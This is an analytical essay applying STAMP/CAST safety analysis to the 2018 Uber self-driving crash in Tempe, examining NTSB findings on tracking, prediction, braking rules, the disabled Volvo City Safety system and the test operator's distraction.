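The pedestrian covered 3.0 metres in 1.7 seconds between the first and second positions, and 4.2 metres in 2.4 seconds between the second and third. Her speed in both intervals was about 1.75 metres per second, a brisk, steady walk straight across the road.

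The pedestrian's first two positions were enough for a warning. If she kept walking in a straight line at the same speed, she would cover another 6.8 metres in the remaining 3.9 seconds and be 12.8 metres from the kerb. The car's lane ran from about 10.2 to 14.3 metres from the kerb, so she would be in it when the car arrived. The car was still 74 metres away and could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but not unusual.

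When the ADS changed the pedestrian's label from "bicycle" to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, it deleted the history of her positions. Only her current position remained, 10.2 metres from the kerb, and speed cannot be calculated from a single position. The ADS treated "other" objects as stationary, so it planned to pass her on the right. That was a good plan for a stationary object at the left edge of the lane, but she was walking to the right, and the plan would have steered the car towards the space she was about to enter. When she had moved another half metre or so, 0.3 seconds later, the plan no longer worked.

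These positions come from lane widths and the NTSB's descriptions, not from logged coordinates, and a real tracking program has to work with noisy measurements instead of two clean points. The estimate still agrees with the physical evidence, since it puts her slightly to the right of the lane's centre at impact and the damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side.

The example also makes the problem look simpler than it was. The label stayed on "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, during which Herzberg must have walked nearly two metres sideways. Even with that history available, the ADS predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Either a second of history was too little, or the goal assigned to bicycles outweighed the sideways movement. The NTSB warns that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those in its table, and it does not explain how the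 ADS weighed a goal against a history. Keeping the history was necessary for a correct prediction, but it is less certain that this would have been enough with the old goals still in place.

### A loss with no reported failure

According to the NTSB, the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ATG had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the investigators found no mechanical defect in the car.

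As with the Mars Polar Lander, an analysis that looks for broken parts would find little here, because each of the software's rules would have worked when tested on its own. Leveson traces most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, which arise when developers make wrong or incomplete assumptions about the controlled system or leave some of its states unhandled. ATG's ADS had both problems. Its goals were based on the assumption that vehicles and bicycles in a lane travel along it, and it had no reliable way to handle a person pushing a bicycle across the lanes.

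By the usual engineering definition, the classifier failed, because it repeatedly labeled a woman on foot as a vehicle. The absence of reported failures means only that the automated driving system's own monitoring flagged none.

After the first radar detection, every label in the NTSB's timeline came from the lidar, although identifying pedestrians was one of the forward camera's main functions. Templeton (2019) noted this in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*. He argued that a camera should have had a better chance of recognising the pedestrian, because a distant person with a bicycle appears in lidar data as a diffuse cloud of dots. He wondered whether the vision system was off or just not very good, and the NTSB's timeline does not settle this. The forward camera's video shows the pedestrian only from about 2 seconds before impact, which may partly explain the lack of camera labels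 in the timeline.

ATG could have expected the wrong labels, which matters more than whether they count as failures. *What's my role?* notes that the ADS used machine-learning components to classify objects and predict their paths, and such components produce some wrong answers even when they work well. Unsteady labels are also common in lidar tracking. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system of fixed roadside sensors that correctly classified 47 of 48 tracked objects, judged by the label each object had for most of its track. But one object's label moved through several classes as the system's estimate of its size grew. The paper suggests giving the system more memory, so that an object's history helps to steady its label. ATG's software instead discarded an object's history when its label changed.

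The design fault worth repairing is that the software's path prediction depended on how it classified the object. A more accurate classifier would have changed labels less often, but each change would still have made the software disregard the object's earlier motion.

A 2023 crash in San Francisco had some of the same features. Another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit and dragged her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recounts that the taxi's software lost track of her during the first collision, classified her correctly only occasionally afterwards, and never regained a sustained track. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that an engineering review identified no hardware or software failure, even though the sensors had registered her. The causes differ, since nothing blocked the car's view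 of Herzberg in Tempe. In both cases, however, the software had sensor data on the pedestrian but did not produce a usable estimate of where she was going.

### Detection, classification and motion

Accounts of the crash often run together three claims about the software, and only two of them are true.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the ADS tracked her until the collision. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), written two months after the crash, wrongly assumed that Uber's systems had been unable to detect her, and tested image-recognition programs on the dashcam video that Uber had released. NTSB investigators who visited the scene at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video.

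The ADS never labelled the victim a pedestrian. But a correct label was not strictly necessary, because a car needs to avoid a cyclist or an unknown object crossing its lane just as much as a pedestrian.

The third claim, that the ADS did not retain her motion, is also true, and it best explains why the predictions were wrong. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, saw its importance before the final report was out, relying on press coverage of the NTSB's findings. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that without a dependable trajectory, the software could not apply a rule that treats any object on a collision course as a danger, whatever its label. Such a rule would be close to a safety constraint in Leveson's sense, and it would need only a few successive positions from the software.

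Templeton likewise called the lost history "the real technical error". He argued that self-driving systems misclassify objects all the time, and that tracking objects without identifying them is partly a way to make up for those errors.

### The missing midblock crossing

The best-known account of the software's error concerns jaywalking. When the NTSB opened its docket in November 2019, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, Bloomberg, 2019) reported that the car could not recognise and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. The claim was well founded, since the investigators had written that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

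The NTSB's wording contributed to the later confusion. In one passage of its final report, the NTSB attributes both the missing pedestrian label and the wrong path to the absence of a crosswalk. In another, it says that the ADS could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The second account fits the rest of the record better. According to the NTSB's description of path prediction, the ADS could predict a midblock crossing for someone it steadily classified as a pedestrian, which would make no sense if it could not apply that label away from crosswalks.

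Sources disagree on whether the missing goal contributed to Herzberg's death. Templeton, who had earlier reported the jaywalking story, concluded that it played no role. The ADS never labelled her a pedestrian, so the rule about pedestrians' goals never applied. The NTSB lists the missing goal as one of three reasons for the wrong predictions, along with the missing pedestrian label and the discarded history.

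Templeton is right about the sequence of events, because the timeline never shows the pedestrian rule in effect. But the NTSB has the better case on the design. If the ADS had switched between classifying her as a pedestrian and as a bicycle, each switch would have deleted her history, and without a crossing goal the software would have had no other indication that she was crossing. With that goal, a single correct classification could have been enough. Anyone repairing the software would therefore want to add the goal as a fallback, even though its absence played no part in this crash.

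ATG had evidence that people cross midblock. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers during testing. Nobody carried that knowledge over into the software's goals, which raises a question about how the company managed risk.

### What ATG changed

ATG had revised this part of the software by the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and used all of them, along with the class, to predict its path. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. These two changes correspond to two of the NTSB's three reasons. ATG also changed how the ADS combined data from its sensors.

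When investigators asked how the changes would have affected the crash, ATG ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. ATG reported that the new software would have detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she was crossing into the car's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

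The figures are plausible. At about 20 metres per second, the car would have had some 80 metres left, enough to stop by braking at around 2.5 metres per second squared. If the software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly at that distance, it would not have needed an emergency response.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it sounds. ATG, which had developed the software involved in the crash, ran the test itself, and the NTSB describes no independent check of the outcome. ATG's engineers had also had six months to revise the software, and they already knew the crash in detail. The result does not show which repair mattered, because the September version included changes beyond those to tracking and goals. That version also classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 4.5 seconds, which the old software never did. A fairer test of the lost history would have kept the old classifier,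 with all its switching, and changed only how the software handled her earlier positions, but the NTSB reports no such test.

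## Why the car did not brake

The ADS recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, once Herzberg was in the car's lane. The car was then about 22 metres from her, its brakes worked and the road was dry. It did not brake for her because of two of ATG's design decisions. The ADS held back hard braking in an emergency, and City Safety, Volvo's own collision warning and braking system, switched off whenever the ADS was driving.

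### "Emergency braking was disabled"

Short accounts of the crash usually treat the two decisions as one. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) use Tempe as a cautionary case in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety and security in AI agents. They write that "emergency braking was disabled" without specifying which system.

The phrase probably comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which described the two systems separately. The report first said that Volvo's functions, including City Safety, were off under computer control. Later, in describing Uber's own software, it cited the company's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" when the computer was driving, to keep the car from behaving erratically.

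On the day the NTSB's preliminary report came out, Fortune (2018) confused Volvo's braking system with Uber's, writing that Uber had disabled Volvo's system to avoid erratic behaviour. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* says the Volvo system determined, 1.3 seconds before impact, that the car needed to brake hard. Volvo's system, City Safety, was off, so the calculation can only have come from Uber's automated driving system (ADS). *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a legal paper, correctly identifies the system as Uber's but says the company wanted to minimise conflicts with human intervention, which is not the reason given in the NTSB's final report.

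The worry about needless braking concerned ATG's developmental software. Volvo's City Safety was off for other reasons. The merged version leads readers to conclude that Volvo's system tended to brake for no reason, but nothing in the NTSB's record supports that.

"Not enabled" was also too simple a description of the ADS, which could brake quite hard in some circumstances. The final report corrected the emergency threshold from the preliminary version's 6.5 metres per second squared (m/s²) to 7 m/s². It also corrected the statement that the software was not designed to alert the operator. The ADS did sound an alert, but only after a delay.

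### The ADS's emergency rules

ATG limited the ADS's braking in two ways. The car could slow by at most 7 m/s², or 0.71 g, and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, could not exceed 5 m/s³. The jerk limit prevents the car from lurching, but it also means the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Tempe police determined that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g at the crash site, so the first limit alone left nearly a quarter of its braking ability unused.

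Under ATG's rules, an emergency was any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit. The NTSB describes what happened next:

1. The ADS began action suppression. For one second it withheld braking while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could take over during this time, but the ADS gave her no alert.
2. If the hazard was still there after that second and the operator had not taken over, the ADS calculated whether braking within its limits would prevent the collision.
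3. If it would, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If it would not, the ADS sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

ATG told investigators that it introduced action suppression because of false alarms. A developmental system sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, and without a pause the car might have made extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The company relied on the operator to respond to real hazards.

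Taken literally, these rules made the third step hard to reach. An emergency began when the car could no longer avoid a collision within its limits. If the obstacle stayed where it was, the car would be closer after the one-second action suppression and would have to brake even harder to stop. The ADS would therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased in the meantime, for example because a pedestrian had moved away or the software had revised its prediction. If the hazard persisted, the ADS would usually give an alert and slow the car gently.

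The lack of a warning during the one-second suppression is harder to defend than the suppression itself. The ADS sounded an alert when the car was about to leave the mapped area and when a sensor or the data recording failed, but it gave no warning of an imminent collision until the suppression ended. In STAMP terms, the ADS's process model contained a hazard that the operator needed to know about, but the design gave her no feedback about it. This criticism comes from applying CAST to the NTSB's record, although the board also notes the missing alert.

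An alert 1.2 seconds before impact might not have saved Herzberg, because earlier in the trip the operator had taken three seconds to respond to an alert that the automated driving system was disengaging. But the actual alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to use.

### How much braking was possible

A short calculation shows how much each of ATG's rules worsened the outcome. It assumes that the brakes follow commands exactly and that Herzberg stays at the point of impact, and it ignores the car's slight slowing for the planned right turn.

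At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second). While deceleration builds up at a constant jerk *j*, a car starting at speed *v* travels *vt* − *jt*³/6 metres in *t* seconds and slows by *jt*²/2. With a jerk of 5 m/s³ for 1.4 seconds, the car would have travelled 25.6 metres and slowed to 15.0 metres per second. Stopping from there at 7 m/s² would have taken another 16.2 metres, for a total of about 42 metres. Without a jerk limit, the car could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately and stopped in about 28 metres.

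The speeds in the ADS's log imply that the car was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before it got there. After that, the ADS could no longer stop the car in time without exceeding its own limits. It detected the emergency a second later, with 22 metres left. The table shows how fast the car would have been going at the point of impact if it had started braking at that moment, from 43.2 mph.

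| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None for Herzberg, as happened | 39 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³ towards 7 m/s², ATG's limits | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) at once | Zero; the car stops about 1.6 metres short |

Full braking could therefore still have just avoided the collision in theory, but a brake delay of less than a tenth of a second would have used up the 1.6-metre margin. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit at about 14 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have prevented a collision with a stationary person, but the car would have hit with only about a fifth of the energy it actually had.

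Herzberg was walking, so braking would also have given her more time to cross the car's path. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have arrived more than 0.4 seconds later, and she would have walked about 0.8 metres further towards its right-hand edge. The speeds in the table therefore slightly understate the value of braking.

Even if the car had braked within ATG's own limits, the collision would have been severe for a pedestrian. The jerk limit would have kept the deceleration below 7 m/s² over the remaining 22 metres. The impact speed would have been 35 mph, or about 31 mph if the calculation includes the car's slowing for the turn, which had already reached roughly 1 m/s².

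Changing only one of the rules would have achieved little in this crash. If ATG had removed action suppression but kept its rule against braking just to soften an impact, the ADS would have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that the collision was unavoidable, then sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. If ATG had changed only the rule about softening impacts, the ADS would have started braking 0.2 seconds before impact, with about 3.5 metres to go, and even braking at 0.92 g would have cut the speed only to about 36 mph. If ATG had removed both rules but kept the jerk limit, the car would have slowed to the 35 mph shown in the table. In its analysis of the ADS's braking, the NTSB discusses suppression, the rule about softening impacts and the 0.71 g ceiling, but not the jerk limit.

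The best-known early estimate falls between the jerk-limited figure and the more optimistic one for immediate braking. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory quotes a Dr. Humphreys, who calculated from the preliminary report that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds. This matches 1.3 seconds of braking at 6.5 m/s², the threshold in that report. But the car would have taken longer than 1.3 seconds to cover the same distance while braking, so it would have slowed further. Braking at the same rate over the remaining 24 metres or so would have brought it down to about 17 mph. Humphreys's conclusion that braking would have improved Herzberg's chances holds either way, provided that the brakes could take effect at once.

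### Why City Safety was off

The car's factory-installed City Safety system warned the driver about a slow or stopped vehicle ahead and braked if the driver did not react. The version on the test car could also detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. According to the NTSB, it was active whenever a person was driving, but not when the experimental software was in control. Airbags and seat-belt pretensioners stayed on in both modes.

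Volvo and ATG told investigators that they considered City Safety and the ADS incompatible, for two reasons. The ATG radars operated on the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the car's brake module to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

Volvo knew that its driver assistance functions would be deactivated and helped to arrange it. The NTSB's report on the car's automation states that Volvo gave ATG access to these functions so that they would switch off smoothly when the ADS engaged. Stanton's account left open whether Volvo had merely failed to prevent the deactivation. Neither of the NTSB's reports states whether Volvo asked what would replace City Safety, which an analyst using CAST would want to investigate next.

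In STAMP terms, two controllers shared one actuator, the device that carries out a controller's commands. Neither Stanton nor the NTSB describes the problem this way, but the description fits the NTSB's facts. City Safety and the ADS each had their own sensors and process model, but both acted through the same brakes. They could conflict in sensing, because their radars could corrupt each other's feedback, and in braking, because the brake module had no rule for competing commands. Stanton labels the deactivation of City Safety an unidentified hazard. Another flaw in his table, "poor coordination between controllers", fits the later evidence better, because both companies had identified the conflict.

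The simplest rule would have been for the brake module to follow whichever system called for harder braking. That would have served the safety constraint that something must brake in time, but it would also have let through every false alarm from either system. The ADS's motion planning would also have had to allow for the car sometimes slowing down without its command. Handling these problems would have taken engineering work, and switching City Safety off during tests was an understandable way to avoid it.

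Switching off City Safety removed the conflict, but also a controller meant to prevent the hazard. ATG did not give the ADS the same abilities. For example, City Safety could brake to reduce the severity of a collision, but the ADS could not brake hard for that purpose. The NTSB concluded that deactivating Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities" had removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk of testing.

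Losing City Safety mattered partly because it worked independently of the ADS. The ADS did not apply its full emergency rules until it predicted that Herzberg would be in the car's path, and its prediction was wrong for more than four seconds. City Safety would have assessed the road separately, using Volvo's radar and camera, so the ADS's mistakes about Herzberg would not have affected it, though it could have made mistakes of its own.

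### What City Safety might have done

Volvo ran simulations to estimate how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers used video from the car's forward-facing cameras to create 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. For each one, they calculated when the system would have identified her as on a collision course. This happened at 50 metres, when she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view.

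According to the NTSB, the simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations by slowing enough for her to walk clear of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds, or about 4 metres of road, before the ADS recognised an emergency. Most of its advantage would have come from braking at once, even if that might not prevent the collision, while the ADS waited.

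The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it shows how City Safety would have behaved if it had recognised a woman pushing a bicycle across a street at night, but not whether it would have recognised her. Volvo also had an interest in a result that favoured its product. The simulation's other assumption, that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed, seems safer because her estimated positions in the NTSB's record fit a steady walk well.

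The car may also have been going slightly too fast for City Safety, whose pedestrian and cyclist detection worked at speeds up to 43 mph. The car was doing about 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began and, according to the ADS's record, dropped below 43 mph a little over a second before impact. The discrepancy may only be rounding, because the actual limit could have been 70 km/h (43.5 mph), a likely figure for a European manufacturer. The NTSB does not discuss it.

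The system was also limited to removing 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing from 43.6 mph to below 10 mph means losing more than 33 mph, which exceeds both limits. The slowdown for the right turn would have removed 4 to 5 mph by itself, which could account for the gap if the simulation included it, but the record does not show whether it did.

Physical tests give some support to Volvo's result:

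- Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.
- The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. It avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph, which is below the speed in Tempe.

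The NTSB concluded from the simulation and these tests that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. The Thatcham test is probably the most persuasive of the three, because it used real sensors and a similar target at the right speed. It cannot establish what would have happened to Herzberg, but it strongly suggests that City Safety would have been of some use.

### False alarms and missed braking

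ATG's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Not counting the Tempe crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking preceded any of these, so they do not show that false alarms were to blame.

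The software's other weaknesses probably made false alarms more common. A program that repeatedly revises its classification of an object and its prediction of where the object is going will sometimes wrongly predict that a harmless object will be in the car's path. If so, action suppression partly compensated for unsteady perception, and one design fault gave ATG a reason to introduce another. This is an inference, because the NTSB does not report how often the ADS raised false alarms or what caused them.

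Without that rate, nobody can say exactly where ATG should have set the threshold, but failing to brake for a real person is much worse than stopping hard for no reason. If it were a hundred times as bad, a figure chosen only for illustration, braking would be the better choice whenever the chance that the hazard was real exceeded about one in a hundred. ATG's rule in effect required far more certainty than that, while each second of delay brought the car about 20 metres closer to the pedestrian.

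The argument from false alarms supports a pause for the ADS to check what it has detected, but it does little to justify withholding hard braking after the check, when the hazard has persisted for a second and the operator has not responded. The NTSB reports no separate reason for that rule. The argument also does not explain why the ADS gave no alert during the pause, since a false alert does not cause a rear-end crash. However, frequent false alerts could have led operators to ignore them.

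The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a developmental system, where errors are expected. It objected that this pause, combined with the rule against braking solely to make a crash less severe, reduced the layers of protection. Its formal finding was that the rule against such braking increased the risks of testing on public roads.

ATG could defend both rules only if something else would reliably brake in a real emergency. Because City Safety was off, the operator was the only remaining backup.

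### What ATG changed

When ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, City Safety's collision warning and automatic braking, including pedestrian detection, now stayed on while the ADS was driving. To stop the interference, ATG moved its own radars to a different frequency, at which they still worked effectively. It also worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority when both initiate emergency braking. The priority depends on the circumstances, but the NTSB gives no further detail.

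Nine months after the crash, ATG removed both obstacles that had made the systems incompatible. This shows that the incompatibility came from design choices that ATG could change, such as the radar frequency. The fix may still have been difficult, and the companies might not have been able to finish it before testing began in Arizona.

ATG also removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the pause to less than a second and testing the effect. It allowed the ADS to brake in an emergency even when braking would only make the collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

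Under the new jerk limit, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If the 7 m/s² ceiling stayed the same, which the NTSB's description suggests but does not confirm, the idealised stopping distance from 44.6 mph drops from 42 metres to about 32. If braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have slowed to about 23 mph by the time it reached Herzberg, compared with 35 mph under the old limit. The braking changes alone would probably have made the collision less severe but not prevented it, unless the extra time had let her get clear.

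ATG told the NTSB that removing action suppression, along with its other changes, had not increased the number of false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from the company and covers only tests at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car with the new limits can stop in about 11 metres, so the software has more time to confirm what it has detected before it must brake hard. The NTSB's record includes no test of whether the ADS could have done without the pause at 45 mph, the speed at which ATG tested in Tempe.

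## The test operator as the last safeguard

ATG relied on the operator to stop the car in an emergency. The NTSB studied her much more closely than Stanton did, and its findings help answer the questions an analyst using CAST would ask about her.

### What ATG asked her to do

Once the ADS was driving, ATG's procedures required the operator to monitor the road and the ADS, take over in an emergency, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and report unusual events on a tablet mounted over the Volvo's own screen. She could "tag" an odd action by the ADS, a fault in the equipment, or something outside the car, such as a stopped school bus. While the car was moving, a tag took one or two touches.

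The NTSB gives two different thresholds for when operators had to take over. According to its final report, ATG expected them to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had made an error or misclassified something. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, a docket document on how ATG ran its tests, gives a lower threshold, requiring the person in the driver's seat to take the wheel or brake for any unsafe manoeuvre, such as running a red light or drifting into another lane.

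Under the stricter version, an operator who saw a person ahead had to wait until she could conclude that the car was not going to respond, because the ADS normally slowed for hazards by itself. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but the NTSB mentions no display of what the software had detected. In STAMP terms, she was supposed to correct a controller without being able to see its process model.

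The operator's training lasted three weeks in July 2017. ATG taught its operators company policies, emergency handling on a closed course, the limits of the ADS and how to tag events, then paired them with a mentor on public roads. The company told investigators that the hovering posture was meant to keep operators vigilant as well as to speed up takeovers. She passed the tests, was never reprimanded, and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. ATG based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which did not measure how well she monitored the road.

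### Where she was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive, while the car was still in ATG's garage, the operator took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the inward-facing camera's view. Her streaming account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The show was *The Voice*, according to Sperling's (2018) *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, which drew on the police report.

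NTSB investigators used the inward-facing video to time the operator's glances. The car spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

In roughly the last three minutes before impact, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it, and the car travelled about 100 metres in that time. During those five seconds, the ADS first detected Herzberg, repeatedly mispredicted her path and began action suppression. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after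 it.

The operator's own account was different. She first told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use until she called 911, as the NTSB reported in May 2018. According to the final report, she also said that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone was on the passenger seat. But her last recorded use of the tablet was about 19 minutes before the crash, and nothing it displayed after that needed her input. She could have looked at the tablet without touching it, but her eyes went to a point below it.

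Green's *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the NTSB's conclusions by a writer on human factors, reports another explanation from the operator, that she was using the messaging app Slack to communicate with ATG's base as part of her job. If so, a CAST analyst would have to ask whether the company's way of working drew her eyes off the road. The streaming log cannot settle this completely, because it shows that the show was playing but not that she watched it at every glance. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone was distracting her, which is the most natural reading of the log, the video and the direction of her gaze together. On either account nobody was watching the road, though the dispute matters for the criminal case against her.

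### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

Four days after the crash, at 10 p.m. and under the same lighting, Tempe police drove the crash car towards the site. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing, stood with a bicycle at points along her likely path. The officer driving could see the pedestrian near the median from 637 feet (194 metres) away, almost ten seconds of travel at 45 mph. This is a best case, since the driver was doing 5 mph and knew what to look for. NTSB investigators also checked the sight line geometrically and found nothing that would have blocked the operator's view in the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

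Even with a clear view, a driver might not have noticed Herzberg straight away. When the ADS first detected her, the car was at the end of a long curve, and the NTSB cites research finding that drivers in a curve do not usually scan outside their lane. The NTSB therefore also considered a later starting point, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight and Herzberg had just entered the neighbouring lane. It calculated that an attentive driver would then have had 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible and still stop short of her.

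That figure looks too strict. The NTSB seems to have taken the time to impact and subtracted the roughly 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. But a car that is braking covers less ground each second, so the better comparison is between distances. At the 0.92 g that police measured, the car needs about 22 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. Subtracting those from the distance available gives the driver more time:

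| Driver could first notice her | Distance to impact | Latest start of full braking, NTSB | Latest start, calculated by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the ADS's first detection | 107 m | 3.5 s later | 4.2 s later |
| On leaving the curve | 74 m | 1.9 s later | 2.6 s later |

The right-hand column is based on brakes that take full effect at once, but real brakes take slightly longer. Even so, the correction strengthens the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

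Green doubts the finding and argues that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. He points out that she wore dark clothes, that the bicycle had no side reflectors, and that a pedestrian far from an intersection is hard to predict. The last point is weaker for this operator, who told investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers on test drives. The city also counted 66 pedestrians in one day on that part of the avenue, although a concert nearby probably raised the number.

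His better argument is that supervising a car is a different task from driving one. He cites research in which even short periods of monitoring an automated vehicle made people less vigilant and slower to respond. The NTSB's attentive driver is already driving, whereas an operator who followed every rule would still have been passively waiting to see whether the ADS would react.

Earlier in the trip, the operator took 3 seconds to respond to an alert. On the pessimistic assumption that a watchful operator would have reacted just as slowly after the car left the curve, full braking would have begun 0.9 seconds before impact, and the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 20 mph instead of 39. An operator who was watching the road could therefore have made a large difference even with slow reactions, though she might not have prevented the collision.

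### Why looking away could seem safe

The obvious reason why looking away made sense to the operator is that in her experience nothing happened when she did.

The operator had driven the 11.2-mile loop in autonomous mode 73 times. (Green counts 72 completed runs before the crash.) The NTSB records that she drove 234 hours for ATG, 152 of them in autonomous mode. The loop made up 18 percent of the total, or about 42 hours. On the night of the crash she had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

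An uneventful record like that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that the ADS had a dangerous failure once in every thousand laps. An operator who drove 73 laps would have a 93 percent chance of never seeing one, while ATG's fleet, which had driven this loop about 50,000 times, would have had about fifty. Even if the ADS failed on one lap in 25, 5 percent of operators who drove 73 laps would see no failures. An operator cannot learn a rate like this from her own driving. Only the company, with the whole fleet's data, could tell her how often to expect a dangerous failure.

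The alerts may also have misled her. She had answered one on that trip, and could easily have concluded that the car would alert her whenever she needed to intervene, even though action suppression began with a second of silence. This is an inference from the system's design, since nobody reports her saying so. The NTSB says that operators learned the system's limitations in training, but neither of its reports specifies whether the training covered that silent second.

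Green goes further and argues that the operator should have been able to count on an alert, because cars with Level 3 automation are supposed to request a takeover in good time. That overstates what she was entitled to expect. ATG's procedures told operators to watch constantly because the system was experimental, and the NTSB describes the intended product as Level 4, which needs no human backup on its mapped routes.

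Finally, the operator had little reason to think anyone would notice her using a phone, because she was alone in the car and supervisors seldom looked at the video. She did know that phones were not allowed in the left seat, a rule displayed on posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe.

### Automation complacency

The NTSB calls what happened automation complacency, a decline in performance that comes from monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. A person who repeatedly checks a machine and finds it working has reason to check less often, so the effect grows as the machine improves. If a car needs correcting once a month instead of every few minutes, its operator has almost nothing to do until she has to act within two or three seconds.

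The NTSB cites evidence from four settings other than driving: simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It summarises the research in one sentence, saying that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, but gives no figures. The board had also named drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of two car crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. Both cars could steer and keep their distance but needed constant supervision. Green cites a 2017 driving study by Large and colleagues in which supervisors spent more and more time on other tasks as their trust in the automation grew.

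In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) drew the same conclusion about ordinary motorists, who he said "do not perform well on tasks requiring passive vigilance". Crash investigations are a biased sample because nobody investigates the trips on which an inattentive driver got home safely. They can show that inattention kills people but not how common inattention is.

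Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so the operator in the crash was not the only one to do so. The company could also have learned from the NTSB's 2017 recommendation, made after the Williston crash, that six carmakers develop better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged and to alert those who are not. The recommendation did not go to ATG, but ATG faced the same problem.

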